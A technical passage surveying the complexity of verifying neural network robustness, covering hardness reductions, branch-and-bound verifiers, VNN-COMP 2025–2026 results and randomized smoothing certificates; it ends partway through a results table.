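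The proof is a reduction from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible that together contain every element in a list. For example, a city may want to open as few fire stations as possible while covering every district. Repeatedly opening the station that covers the most remaining districts opens at most about ln N times the minimum number of stations, where N is the number of districts. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a noticeably better factor.

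A simple network shows how set cover becomes a question about l_1 distance. It has one input x_i per station, and the original input sets all of them to 0 (closed). One ReLU unit per station computes

t_i = max(0, 100·x_i − 99)

which stays at 0 until x_i reaches 0.99 and equals 1 when x_i is 1. One more unit per district computes max(0, 1 − T), where T is the sum of t_i over the stations that cover the district. Its output is 1 if all those stations are closed and 0 if at least one is fully open. The classifier changes its label when the sum of these outputs over all districts falls to 1/2 or below.

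If the smallest solution has k stations, opening them changes the label with an l_1 distortion of k. No perturbation with a distortion below 0.99k can change the label, because every district needs a station with t_i above 0, and each such station adds more than 0.99 to the distortion. An algorithm that estimated the smallest distortion within some factor would therefore estimate k within almost the same factor. The threshold at 0.99 rules out the fractional inputs that broke the 2017 hardness proof. Without the threshold, if there were three districts and three stations that each covered two of them, half-opening every station would give a distortion of 1.5, while any real solution needs at least 2.

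This argument depends on the norm. In l_2, opening k stations takes a perturbation of size only √k. In l_infinity, a perturbation of size 1 can open every station, so the size of the perturbation does not depend on k. Weng and colleagues state their theorem only for l_1.

### Networks that defeat every factor

In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result that does not depend on the norm. They show that approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer.

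To turn a statement about maximum output into one about distance, take a network f with no biases (added constants). Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so if its maximum over the unit ball around the origin is M, its maximum over the ball of radius r is rM. Build a classifier that changes its label when f(x) reaches a positive constant δ. Its minimum distortion at the origin is δ/M if M > 0, and no adversarial example exists if M = 0. Any algorithm that estimates the distortion within a fixed factor, however large, must therefore distinguish M = 0 from M > 0.

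Making that distinction is NP-hard for bias-free networks with one hidden layer. The reason is a link with geometry that Froese and colleagues use. A zonotope is a shape made from a list of vectors a_1, …, a_k by adding them together in all possible ways, each multiplied by some number between 0 and 1. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length in the plane, for example, give a square. In a direction x, the shape extends as far as the sum of max(0, a_i·x), since the farthest point uses in full exactly those vectors that point towards x. A zonotope Z fits inside another zonotope Z' if and only if Z extends no farther than Z' in any direction. With b_j as the vectors of Z', that means the network

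f(x) = Σ max(0, a_i·x) − Σ max(0, b_j·x)

is never positive. It has one hidden layer and no biases. Deciding whether one zonotope fits inside another is coNP-hard, so deciding whether such a network is ever positive is NP-hard.

A case with two inputs shows how sensitive the distortion can be. Let Z' be the unit square, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let Z be the line segment from the origin to (1 + s, 1). The network is

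f(x, y) = max(0, (1 + s)x + y) − max(0, x) − max(0, y)

At s = 0, the segment is the diagonal of the square and f is never positive, so M = 0. For a small positive s, the end of the segment sticks out of the square and M = s. With δ = 0.05, the minimum distortion at the origin is 0.5 for s = 0.1, 50 for s = 0.001 and infinite for s = 0. It is easy to see in two dimensions whether the segment sticks out, but with hundreds of vectors in hundreds of dimensions, no polynomial-time method can determine this in every case unless P = NP.

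The argument does not need infinite distances. If M is positive, it is at least some tiny number that we can compute from the written length of the weights, so we can choose δ small enough that the nearest adversarial example lies within 0.03 of the origin. It is still NP-hard, in every l_p norm, to decide whether an adversarial example lies within 0.03 or none exists at any distance, even though these two cases are about as far apart as they can be in a robustness question.

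This limits what attacks and certificates can guarantee together. If a polynomial-time attack and a polynomial-time certification method always produced bounds on the distortion within a factor of a million of each other, we could use them to answer the question above in polynomial time. So unless P = NP, the bounds from every such pair differ by more than that factor on some network. The gap alone does not show whether the attack's bound or the certificate's bound is loose.

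Another popular shortcut uses the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest amount by which its output can change per unit of distance between inputs. Dividing the margin at an input by this constant gives a radius within which the label cannot change. But Froese and colleagues show that computing the constant is also NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, in every l_p norm, and that approximating it is NP-hard for networks with two or more.

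### Ignoring small differences in the score

In the construction above, δ may have thousands of zeros after the decimal point, and no practical system depends on score differences that small. This raises the question of whether the problem becomes easy if the verifier may ignore them.

Estimating the maximum output of the four-units-per-clause network to within a few per cent is still NP-hard. Soltanalian shows this using a theorem that Johan Håstad published in 2001. The theorem implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which some assignment satisfies every clause from formulas in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. If m is the number of clauses, the network's maximum output is m/3 for the satisfiable formulas and at most 0.3m for the others, so an estimate that accurate would distinguish them.

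A similar result covers networks with smooth units. For a unit such as tanh, nobody has shown, without relying on unproved hypotheses, that any algorithm can decide exact verification. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, therefore allow a tolerance. The verifier must answer yes if some permitted input brings the output within a distance δ of a target region, and no if every permitted input leaves it more than 2δ away. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. Even with this tolerance, the problem is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid, GELU and other common smooth units, in networks with only six units per layer.

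### Shallow, narrow and low-dimensional networks

Hardness does not require depth, since the zonotope networks and the four-units-per-clause network all have one hidden layer. In Soltanalian's network, each hidden unit also has at most three inputs. But these networks need many inputs overall. When a network has few inputs and few layers, a verifier can list all its linear regions. According to Froese and colleagues, a network with d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n units each has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units, each unit draws one line across the plane. These lines divide the plane into at most 500,501 regions, and a laptop can check them all.

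For fixed d and ℓ, this count is polynomial in n, so the problem is in P. But the exponent quickly becomes impractical. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have only five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units each, yet the bound for them is 50^30, or about 10^51.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs d if it has an algorithm whose running time is exponential in d alone, such as 2^d · n². For one hidden layer with 1,000 units and ten inputs, that would be about a billion steps, compared with 10^30 for listing regions. Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether a network is ever positive is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer. The problem is therefore not fixed-parameter tractable unless a large family of other problems is too, including the search for a group of k mutual friends in a social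 network. Their reduction starts from a version of this search in which the users are divided into k teams and the group must have one member from each. The number of network inputs grows only in proportion to k, however many users there are.

With unlimited depth, a single input is enough. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network with one input number is ever positive is NP-hard when the number of layers can grow. The power of depth comes from folding. Two ReLU units can compute

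2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. Feeding the result into a copy of the same two units folds the interval again. After 30 such layers, with 60 units in total, the output has 2^30 (about a billion) linear pieces. Each fold depends on which half of the interval the current value lies in, so one number can carry 30 true-or-false values into the network.

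Narrow layers do not make verification easy either. Bournez and colleagues show that it is NP-complete for feedforward ReLU networks with four inputs and at most four units per layer. They store a string of bits in one input as a base-4 fraction, with digit 1 for each 0 and digit 3 for each 1. Fractions that start with digit 1 are at most 0.5 and those that start with digit 3 are at least 0.75, so a continuous function can read the first digit. But a box of inputs also contains numbers with other digits, just as it contained fractional truth values in the 3-SAT networks. They prove that no continuous function can map every number in the box to a valid code, unless it maps them all to the same one. Their network therefore uses its fourth coordinate to flag any input in which it reads an invalid digit. If such a network runs repeatedly on its own output, with no limit on the number of steps,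 no algorithm can decide in every case whether it ever reaches a given region.

### Random noise on every weight

Hardness proofs use carefully chosen weights, so the difficulty may disappear when the weights are slightly off. This happened with the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programmes, which takes exponential time on specially built examples. Spielman and Teng showed in 2004 that adding a little random noise to any example makes the method's expected running time polynomial. Researchers call this approach smoothed analysis.

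Soltanalian asks whether noise makes exact verification easier in the same way. An adversary chooses a network, then every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and is clipped to the range from −2 to 2 and rounded. Soltanalian's theorem is that, if NP is not contained in BPP, no exact verifier has an expected running time polynomial in the size of the network, the number of digits and 1/σ for every choice of the adversary. This already holds at σ = 1/2048 for networks with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1. BPP is the class of problems that randomised polynomial-time algorithms solve with a small chance of error. The assumption that it does not contain NP is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, and complexity theorists widely believe it.

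The proof uses the gap of one tenth. Soltanalian puts the threshold halfway between m/3 and 0.3m, so the maximum output is at least m/60, or about 0.017m, from the threshold in either case. The network has at most 14m + 4 weights and biases. Summing their possible effects on the output shows that noise of this size shifts it by at most about 0.009m on average. Both quantities grow in proportion to m, so the margin also exceeds the average shift in larger networks, and the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). A formula in which only one clause has to fail would not work, because its margin stays the same while the total effect of the noise grows.

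*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* shows that hard cases need not rely on exact coincidences among the weights, but the result is narrower than the title may suggest. The noise is small, and by the same accounting the proof would fail at about twice the level. Its size is also fixed in absolute terms, regardless of the size of the weight it affects. Because the adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, or that noise never helps a particular verifier.

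### Convex scores and the choice of norm

For some networks, robustness is easy to compute in one norm and hard in another. One such network is built from a graph with d vertices. It has one input per vertex, and its output is the sum of |x_i − x_j| over all edges. Each edge needs two ReLU units, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). Soltanalian notes that the maximum of this function over the box [0, 1]^d is the size of the graph's largest cut, which is the largest number of edges that can run between two groups of vertices when every vertex is in one group or the other.

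The function is convex, so each input can be moved to one end of its range without lowering the output. The maximum is therefore attained at a corner of the box. At a corner, an edge adds 1 if its two vertices have different values and 0 otherwise, so the output is the number of edges between the vertices at 0 and the vertices at 1. Maximising the output means finding the largest cut in the graph, which is NP-hard.

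Suppose a classifier changes its label when the output reaches 1, and the original input is the origin. The l_infinity ball of radius ε is a box with sides of length 2ε, so the maximum output in it is 2ε times the largest cut. The l_1 ball has only 2d corners, each of which changes a single input by ε or −ε. The output at each corner is ε times the number of edges that meet at the corresponding vertex. For a pentagon, the largest cut has 4 of the 5 edges and two edges meet at every vertex, so the minimum distortion is 1/8 in l_infinity and 1/2 in l_1. With 100 vertices, an l_1 verifier needs to check 200 corners, but the l_infinity ball has 2^100.

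The shortcut for l_1 works for every network whose score is a convex function of its input, and around any original input. If the label changes when the score rises above a threshold, a verifier only has to run the network at the 2d corners of the l_1 ball, which means 6,144 runs for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. If the label changes when the score falls below a threshold, the verifier has to minimise a convex function, which is easy in all the usual norms. Froese and colleagues similarly prove that, for convex networks, the Lipschitz constant for l_1 distances can be computed in polynomial time, and the one for l_infinity distances is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, in line with the 2^d corners of the l_infinity ball.

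An l_2 ball has no corners, and even when the dimension d is small there is no short list of points to check. For bias-free convex networks with one hidden layer, the maximum over the l_2 unit ball equals the length of the longest vector in a zonotope. Froese and colleagues cite several independent proofs that computing this maximum is W[1]-hard in d. By this measure, l_2 is harder than l_infinity for such networks, although the usual ordering by ball size would suggest the opposite.

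This is consistent with the hardness of l_1 distortion that Weng and colleagues proved. In the fire-station network, the score has to fall for the label to change, and the score is not convex, because opening a station has no effect up to 0.99, then lowers the score steeply, then has no effect again. The l_1 norm makes verification easy only when combined with convexity.

### A patch of one colour

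Restricting the perturbation can also make the problem easy. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) studies perturbations to a rectangular patch of an image, for networks whose hidden units output +1 or −1 depending on the sign of their weighted sum. Deciding robustness is NP-complete if each pixel in the patch can take its own value, but takes polynomial time if the whole patch must be a single colour, which the attacker can choose freely.

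For a fixed patch position, the weighted sum in each first-layer unit is a linear function of c, so it changes sign at most once as c increases. A first layer with 1,000 units therefore divides the possible colours into at most 1,001 intervals. Later layers depend on c only through the first layer's outputs, so the label is constant on each interval. The verifier tries one colour per interval and repeats this for every patch position.

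The argument fails for ReLU networks, because an active ReLU unit passes on the exact value of its weighted sum and later layers can fold it again. The hardness result for single-input networks shows that a deep ReLU network can be hard to verify even when it has only one input.

### How closely one can approximate the largest cut

The largest-cut network is hard to maximise exactly over an l_infinity ball, but it is much easier to approximate than the zonotope networks. All its output weights are positive, so nothing cancels, and dividing the vertices at random cuts half the edges on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees at least 0.878 of the largest cut. Instead of putting each vertex in one of two groups, it gives each vertex an arrow of length 1. An edge counts fully if its two arrows point in opposite directions, and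 less at smaller angles. Assignments to two groups are the special case in which all arrows lie along one line, so the best total over all arrows is an upper bound on the largest cut, which makes this method a relaxation.

For the pentagon, the best arrangement puts neighbouring arrows 144 degrees apart and gives a total of about 4.52, while the largest cut is 4. The relaxation therefore certifies that the classifier has no adversarial example within an l_infinity distance of 0.11, while the minimum distortion is 0.125. For any graph, the certified radius is at least 0.878 times the minimum distortion.

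Until 2026, the evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better factor rested on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two variables and the value of either one determines the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all constraints can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The same release contained separate proofs of optimal NP-hardness for the largest cut and for constraint problems in general, which do not use the conjecture.

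For the largest-cut network, this means the 0.878 guarantee is the best possible in polynomial time unless P = NP. This network's minimum l_infinity distortion is easy to estimate within about 14% but NP-hard to estimate within any smaller fixed factor. The new proofs do not strengthen the hardness results for other networks. For the zonotope networks, approximation within any factor was already known to be hard assuming only P ≠ NP.

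### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Other hardness results rest on an assumption that was refuted in the same month. P ≠ NP implies only that 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time. Many researchers assumed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c > 0. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another algorithm a day later, which an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, and both results have Lean proofs.

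The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the running time in OpenAI's manuscript as 2^O(n log log n / √log n). The Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound, with log log n squared, which also refutes the hypothesis. Both exponents grow only a little more slowly than n, and much faster than the log n of a polynomial-time algorithm.

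The claimed refutation of ETH has no practical effect on verifiers so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the manuscript's parameters that the algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every assignment for inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula that large.

The theoretical effect depends on what each lower bound assumed:

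| Result | Assumption | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues: no (1 − o(1)) ln n approximation of l_1 distortion in polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Weng and colleagues: no such approximation in 2^o(n^c) time, for some fixed c between 0 and 1 | Exponential Time Hypothesis | False |
| Froese and colleagues: no approximation of the maximum within any factor in polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Open |
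| Froese and colleagues: verification is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs | FPT ≠ W[1] | Open |
| Froese and colleagues: listing all regions is essentially the fastest method | Exponential Time Hypothesis | False |
| Bournez and colleagues: no polynomial-time verifier for networks of width 4 | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Soltanalian: noise on the weights does not make exact verification easy | NP not contained in BPP | Open |

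A lower bound may still be true even if the assumption behind its proof is false. Nobody has found a method for low-dimensional networks that is much faster than listing the regions, but the argument that none can exist no longer works. The running-time bound of Weng and colleagues is easier to repair. It still holds, with a slightly smaller constant c, if we assume instead that 3-SAT takes more than 2^(n^0.99) steps, which OpenAI's algorithm does not contradict.

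It is less clear whether FPT ≠ W[1], meaning that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. One of the main reasons to believe this was that the Exponential Time Hypothesis implies it. The refutation of the hypothesis removes that reason but does not show that FPT ≠ W[1] is false.

P ≠ NP also remains open. The refutation lowered Aaronson's estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP. His estimate rose again in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. A proof of P ≠ NP would make the polynomial-time results of Weng, Froese and Bournez and their colleagues unconditional. Soltanalian's theorem about noise would still depend on its own assumption, since P ≠ NP does not rule out fast randomised algorithms for problems in NP.

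## What proofs can settle in practice: exact solvers and certified bounds

Although 3-SAT is NP-complete, engineers routinely run SAT solvers on formulas with many thousands of variables, because formulas from real problems tend to have structure that a solver can exploit. Nobody chose the weights of a trained network to encode a hard formula, so good verifiers might be able to decide robustness for the networks people use.

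VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, includes a benchmark by Edoardo Manino that turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks with up to 100 inputs and 700 hidden units. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100, with a time limit of about 100 seconds each. In the same competition, the winning tool left unanswered 40 of 200 questions about CIFAR-100 classifiers, which are trained to sort small photographs into 100 classes and encode no formula. So a trained network can be harder to verify than a moderately sized network of the kind used in the hardness proof, and only measurements can show where verification becomes hard.

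### Branch and bound

An exact verifier for the l_infinity norm first uses the range of each input value in the ball to compute lower and upper limits, l and u, for the weighted sum z of every hidden unit. If l is at least 0, the unit is active throughout the ball and outputs z. If u is at most 0, the unit always outputs 0. Only units with l below 0 and u above 0 are undecided, and in a small ball these may be a small minority.

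Each undecided unit needs a yes-or-no choice. The verifier can write it as a variable a that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive, and impose four constraints on the unit's output r:

r ≥ 0,  r ≥ z,  r ≤ u·a,  r ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a is 1, the second and fourth constraints force r to equal z. If a is 0, the first and third force r to equal 0. The rest of the network is linear, so the robustness question becomes a mixed-integer programme, a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for these problems.

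Allowing a to take any value between 0 and 1 gives a relaxation. The last two constraints then combine into

r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

which is the straight line through the ReLU's values at z = l and z = u. With r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z, this line encloses the graph of the ReLU in a triangle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe how the leading verifiers use it. They keep the upper line and replace the two lower constraints with a single line r ≥ λz, where λ can be any slope from 0 to 1. Substituting these lines into the network, from the output back to the input, yields one linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over the ball is easy to compute, because each input value simply moves to whichever end of its range lowers the function.

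If this minimum is positive, the network is robust at that input and the verifier stops. If not, it picks an undecided unit and creates two sub-problems, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. In each, that unit's triangle disappears and the limits on other units often tighten. The verifier computes new bounds, discards every sub-problem with a positive bound, and splits the rest. It finishes when no sub-problems remain or when it finds an adversarial example. This procedure, called branch and bound, still splits on every unit in the worst case.

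### One split on two units

Take network B from the background section and lower its constant from 2 to 1.25, so that the score is

1.25 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)

and the label is "positive" while the score is above zero. Let the original input be 0 and the radius 2. The score is 1.25 for x up to 0, falls to 0.25 at x = 1 and stays there, so the network is robust on the whole ball from −2 to 2.

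The first unit's weighted sum ranges from −2 to 2 and the second's from −3 to 1, so both units are undecided. The first unit lowers the score, so the verifier needs an upper bound on its output, which is 2(x + 2)/4 = x/2 + 1. The second raises the score, so the verifier needs a lower bound, λ(x − 1). Together they give

score ≥ 1.25 − (x/2 + 1) + λ(x − 1)

| Slope λ | Bound as a function of x | Smallest value for x from −2 to 2 |
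|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 − x/2 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −0.75 + x/2 | −1.75 |

The slope of 1/2 gives the best possible bound, but that bound is still negative, so it does not prove robustness. Current verifiers find good slopes by gradient ascent, which takes little compute because every slope gives a valid bound.

Now split on the first unit:

- If it is inactive, x lies between −2 and 0. The second unit's weighted sum then lies between −3 and −1, so that unit is inactive too, and the score is exactly 1.25.
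- If it is active, x lies between 0 and 2 and the unit outputs exactly x. The second unit is still undecided, but a slope of 1 gives 1.25 − x + (x − 1) = 0.25.

Both bounds are positive, so one split completes the proof and the second unit doesn't need to be split. The overall bound rises from −0.25 to 0.25, which is the true minimum. If the constant were 0.9 instead of 1.25, the active half would give a bound of −0.1. The network's score at x = 1 would also be exactly −0.1, so that input would be an adversarial example.

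### Early solvers: hours for 300 units

Katz and colleagues tested the local robustness of one of their collision-avoidance networks, with 300 ReLU units, around five inputs. At one of these inputs, their solver Reluplex proved robustness at every radius they tried:

| l_infinity radius | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds | 6 | 221 | 1,331 | 4,344 | 14,560 |

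Increasing the radius tenfold increased the time by a factor of about 2,400, from six seconds to four hours. A larger ball leaves more units undecided, and each can double the work. The time also depends on whether an adversarial example exists. For another input, Reluplex found an adversarial example within 0.05 in 24 seconds, but needed 609 seconds to prove there was none within 0.025.

Four hours is still far less than a search of 2^300 patterns would take. Katz and colleagues often found that, after splitting on about 10% of the units, tighter bounds settled the rest. Solvers without this kind of specialisation did badly. On eight simple test questions about these networks, the commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three in about a second each and reached the four-hour limit on the other five. According to its logs, it timed out whenever it had to split cases.

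Mixed-integer programming improved greatly once researchers gave the solver tighter limits l and u for each unit. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used this approach to compute the true robust accuracy of a classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. At an l_infinity radius of 0.1, they found a misclassified input in the ball for 4.38% of the test images and proved there was none for the rest, so robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%. The relaxation used to train this classifier had guaranteed only that robust error was at most 5.8%.

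### What verifiers solved in 2025 and 2026

The collision-avoidance networks are now a routine test. VNN-COMP includes 186 queries about them, each with a 116-second limit. In 2026, three tools answered all of them, often in a few seconds. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

The winner in both years was α,β-CROWN, which combines the linear bounds described above with branch and bound on a graphics processor (GPU). In 2025 it solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the main track (95%), according to the results in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373 (94%), on a set that included several harder benchmarks. An instance is one network with one question and one time limit, and a tool solves it by giving either a proof or a counterexample. These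 are the results of α,β-CROWN on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Network parameters | Perturbable inputs | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
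| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but in some of its instances only a single pixel can change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. They accounted for 77 of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN failed to solve in 2026.

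The overall percentages depend heavily on which instances are included. Sentence classifiers with 4,000 parameters make up almost a third of the 2026 instances, and without them the share solved falls to 91%. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, by contrast, leaves out every image that a basic relaxation could verify, so its 80% success rate covers only the harder images. Failures include crashes and inconclusive answers as well as time-outs, all of which score zero.

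Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that memory is a further limit, because standard implementations must fit the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single GPU. One layer of 262,144 units with 4,096 inputs takes about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. They spread the weights over two GPUs, which reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks without changing a single bit of the bounds. During branch and bound, however, the slopes stored for each unit took up more memory than the weights.

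### Trusting a verifier's answer

The organisers can check an adversarial example reported by a tool by running the network on it, but they have no comparable way to check a proof. The competition therefore counts a proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

This rule can miss errors. On the 200 CIFAR-100 instances in 2025, the tool NNV reported 190 proofs while α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 instances must have received both answers. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues scored the results under two rules for accepting counterexamples. Under the first, NNV received no penalties and won the benchmark. The second allowed a numerical tolerance of one millionth and counted 19 of NNV's proofs as errors.

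In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, but it is unclear whether all of these proofs are correct. The benchmark's creators had already removed the images for which they could find an adversarial example, so a competitor had little chance of refuting a false proof. The creators warn that this version of the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

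Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, addresses this by planting adversarial examples that ordinary attacks have trouble finding. In 2025 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 of its instances, so the 30 proofs reported by two other tools were false. In 2026 α,β-CROWN made one error on a new version.

Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs may be very long, and unless NP equals coNP, some robust cases have no short proof. But even a long proof would remove the need to trust a large, fast-changing program, as long as the checker is simple. These programs can now be built quickly. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came second in 2026, with 3,108 instances solved and no recorded errors.

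### Relaxations without splitting

A verifier can also compute a bound once and stop, which takes polynomial time but leaves some robust inputs uncertified.

The method that needs the least computation, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each unit from the ranges in the previous layer. It ignores how units depend on one another. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x1 and x2 range from −1 to 1, one unit computes x1 + x2 and another computes x1 − x2. Each lies between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between −4 and 4. But the sum is 2·x1, which lies between −2 and 2. Linear bounds give the correct range because they keep the dependence on the original inputs.

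Such errors build up with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some intermediate linear bounds with interval bounds, the output bounds changed by up to about 6 in the 256×4 network and by up to 792 in the deeper 256×6 network.

The 2026 competition also shows how much linear bounds miss, because one entrant, SuperSimple, used the same family of bounds as α,β-CROWN but never split:

| Benchmark | Proofs by α,β-CROWN, with splitting | Proofs by SuperSimple, without splitting |
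|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 121 | 120 |
| Collision avoidance | 139 | 54 |
| Sentence classification | 418 | 161 |
| Deliberately altered networks | 96 | 28 |

A single pass did almost as well as branch and bound on the malware classifiers, but it missed 85 of 139 true properties on the collision-avoidance networks. The last row includes networks rewritten by ReluSplitter, a program that makes more of a network's units undecided without changing the function the network computes. This rewriting leaves the adversarial examples and true robust accuracy unchanged but lowers certified accuracy under a weak verifier, so certified accuracy depends partly on how the network is written.

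Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked whether better optimisation could close this gap. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, they showed that many existing methods are versions of one relaxation that encloses each unit separately, like the triangle above. They then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds this relaxation can give for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Even these bounds did little to close the gap between certified and empirical results, so the obstacle was the relaxation rather than the optimisation.

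The two-unit example has the same barrier. With a separate triangle for each unit, its best bound is −0.25, whatever slopes the verifier uses. At x = 1, the triangles allow the first unit to output 1.5 while the second outputs 0, although the first unit's true output is 1. Since max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) is never above 1, the verifier can exclude this combination by adding the joint constraint r1 − r2 ≤ 1, which raises the bound to 0.25 without a split.

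Tjandraatmadja and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, relaxed each unit together with all its separate inputs instead of only their weighted sum. Recent versions of α,β-CROWN add constraints that link several units, some derived from earlier splits. Both methods can give tighter bounds than the original barrier allows, but no such scheme can be both fast and exact for all networks unless P = NP. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved, without assuming P ≠ NP, that joint relaxations over several units also fail to give exact bounds for some networks. In practice, verifiers use these relaxations to reduce the number of splits.

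### Certifying a noise-averaged classifier

Randomized smoothing avoids the inside of the network altogether. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and define a new classifier g. To label an input x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and returns the label that f gives most often. If f returns this label with a probability p above 1/2, then g keeps the same label everywhere within

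σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of x in the l_2 norm. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The formula comes from the least robust classifier that gives the top label with probability p under noise around x. This classifier has a flat boundary. If the boundary lies at distance d from x, a noisy copy of x falls on the same side as x with probability Φ(d/σ). Setting this equal to p and solving for d gives the radius.

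Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from random samples. Suppose f gives the same label to all of 100,000 noisy copies of an image. Then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.95, the largest that 100,000 samples can certify at that noise level. The method needs only the labels that f returns, so it works for networks far too large for branch and bound.

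The guarantee covers g, not f, and holds only with the stated confidence. At 99.9% confidence per image, a test set of 10,000 images could have up to ten wrong certificates on average. Deploying g also requires running f many times per image, which gives only an estimate of g's label.

Smoothing with Gaussian noise suits the l_2 norm much better than l_infinity. A common benchmark for CIFAR-10 uses an l_infinity radius of 8/255, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The corners of this ball lie at an l_2 distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, from its centre. Even if all 100,000 samples agree, the certificate above covers the whole ball only when σ is at least 0.46. Noise that strong hides much of the image, since pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

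### Certified and empirical accuracy at 8/255

For l_infinity, most certified results therefore come from networks trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen contributed six such networks to VNN-COMP 2026 and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. If the time-outs are the only undecided images, true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the sum of certified accuracy and time-outs, as in the last column:

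| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time-outs | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04 to 72.62% |
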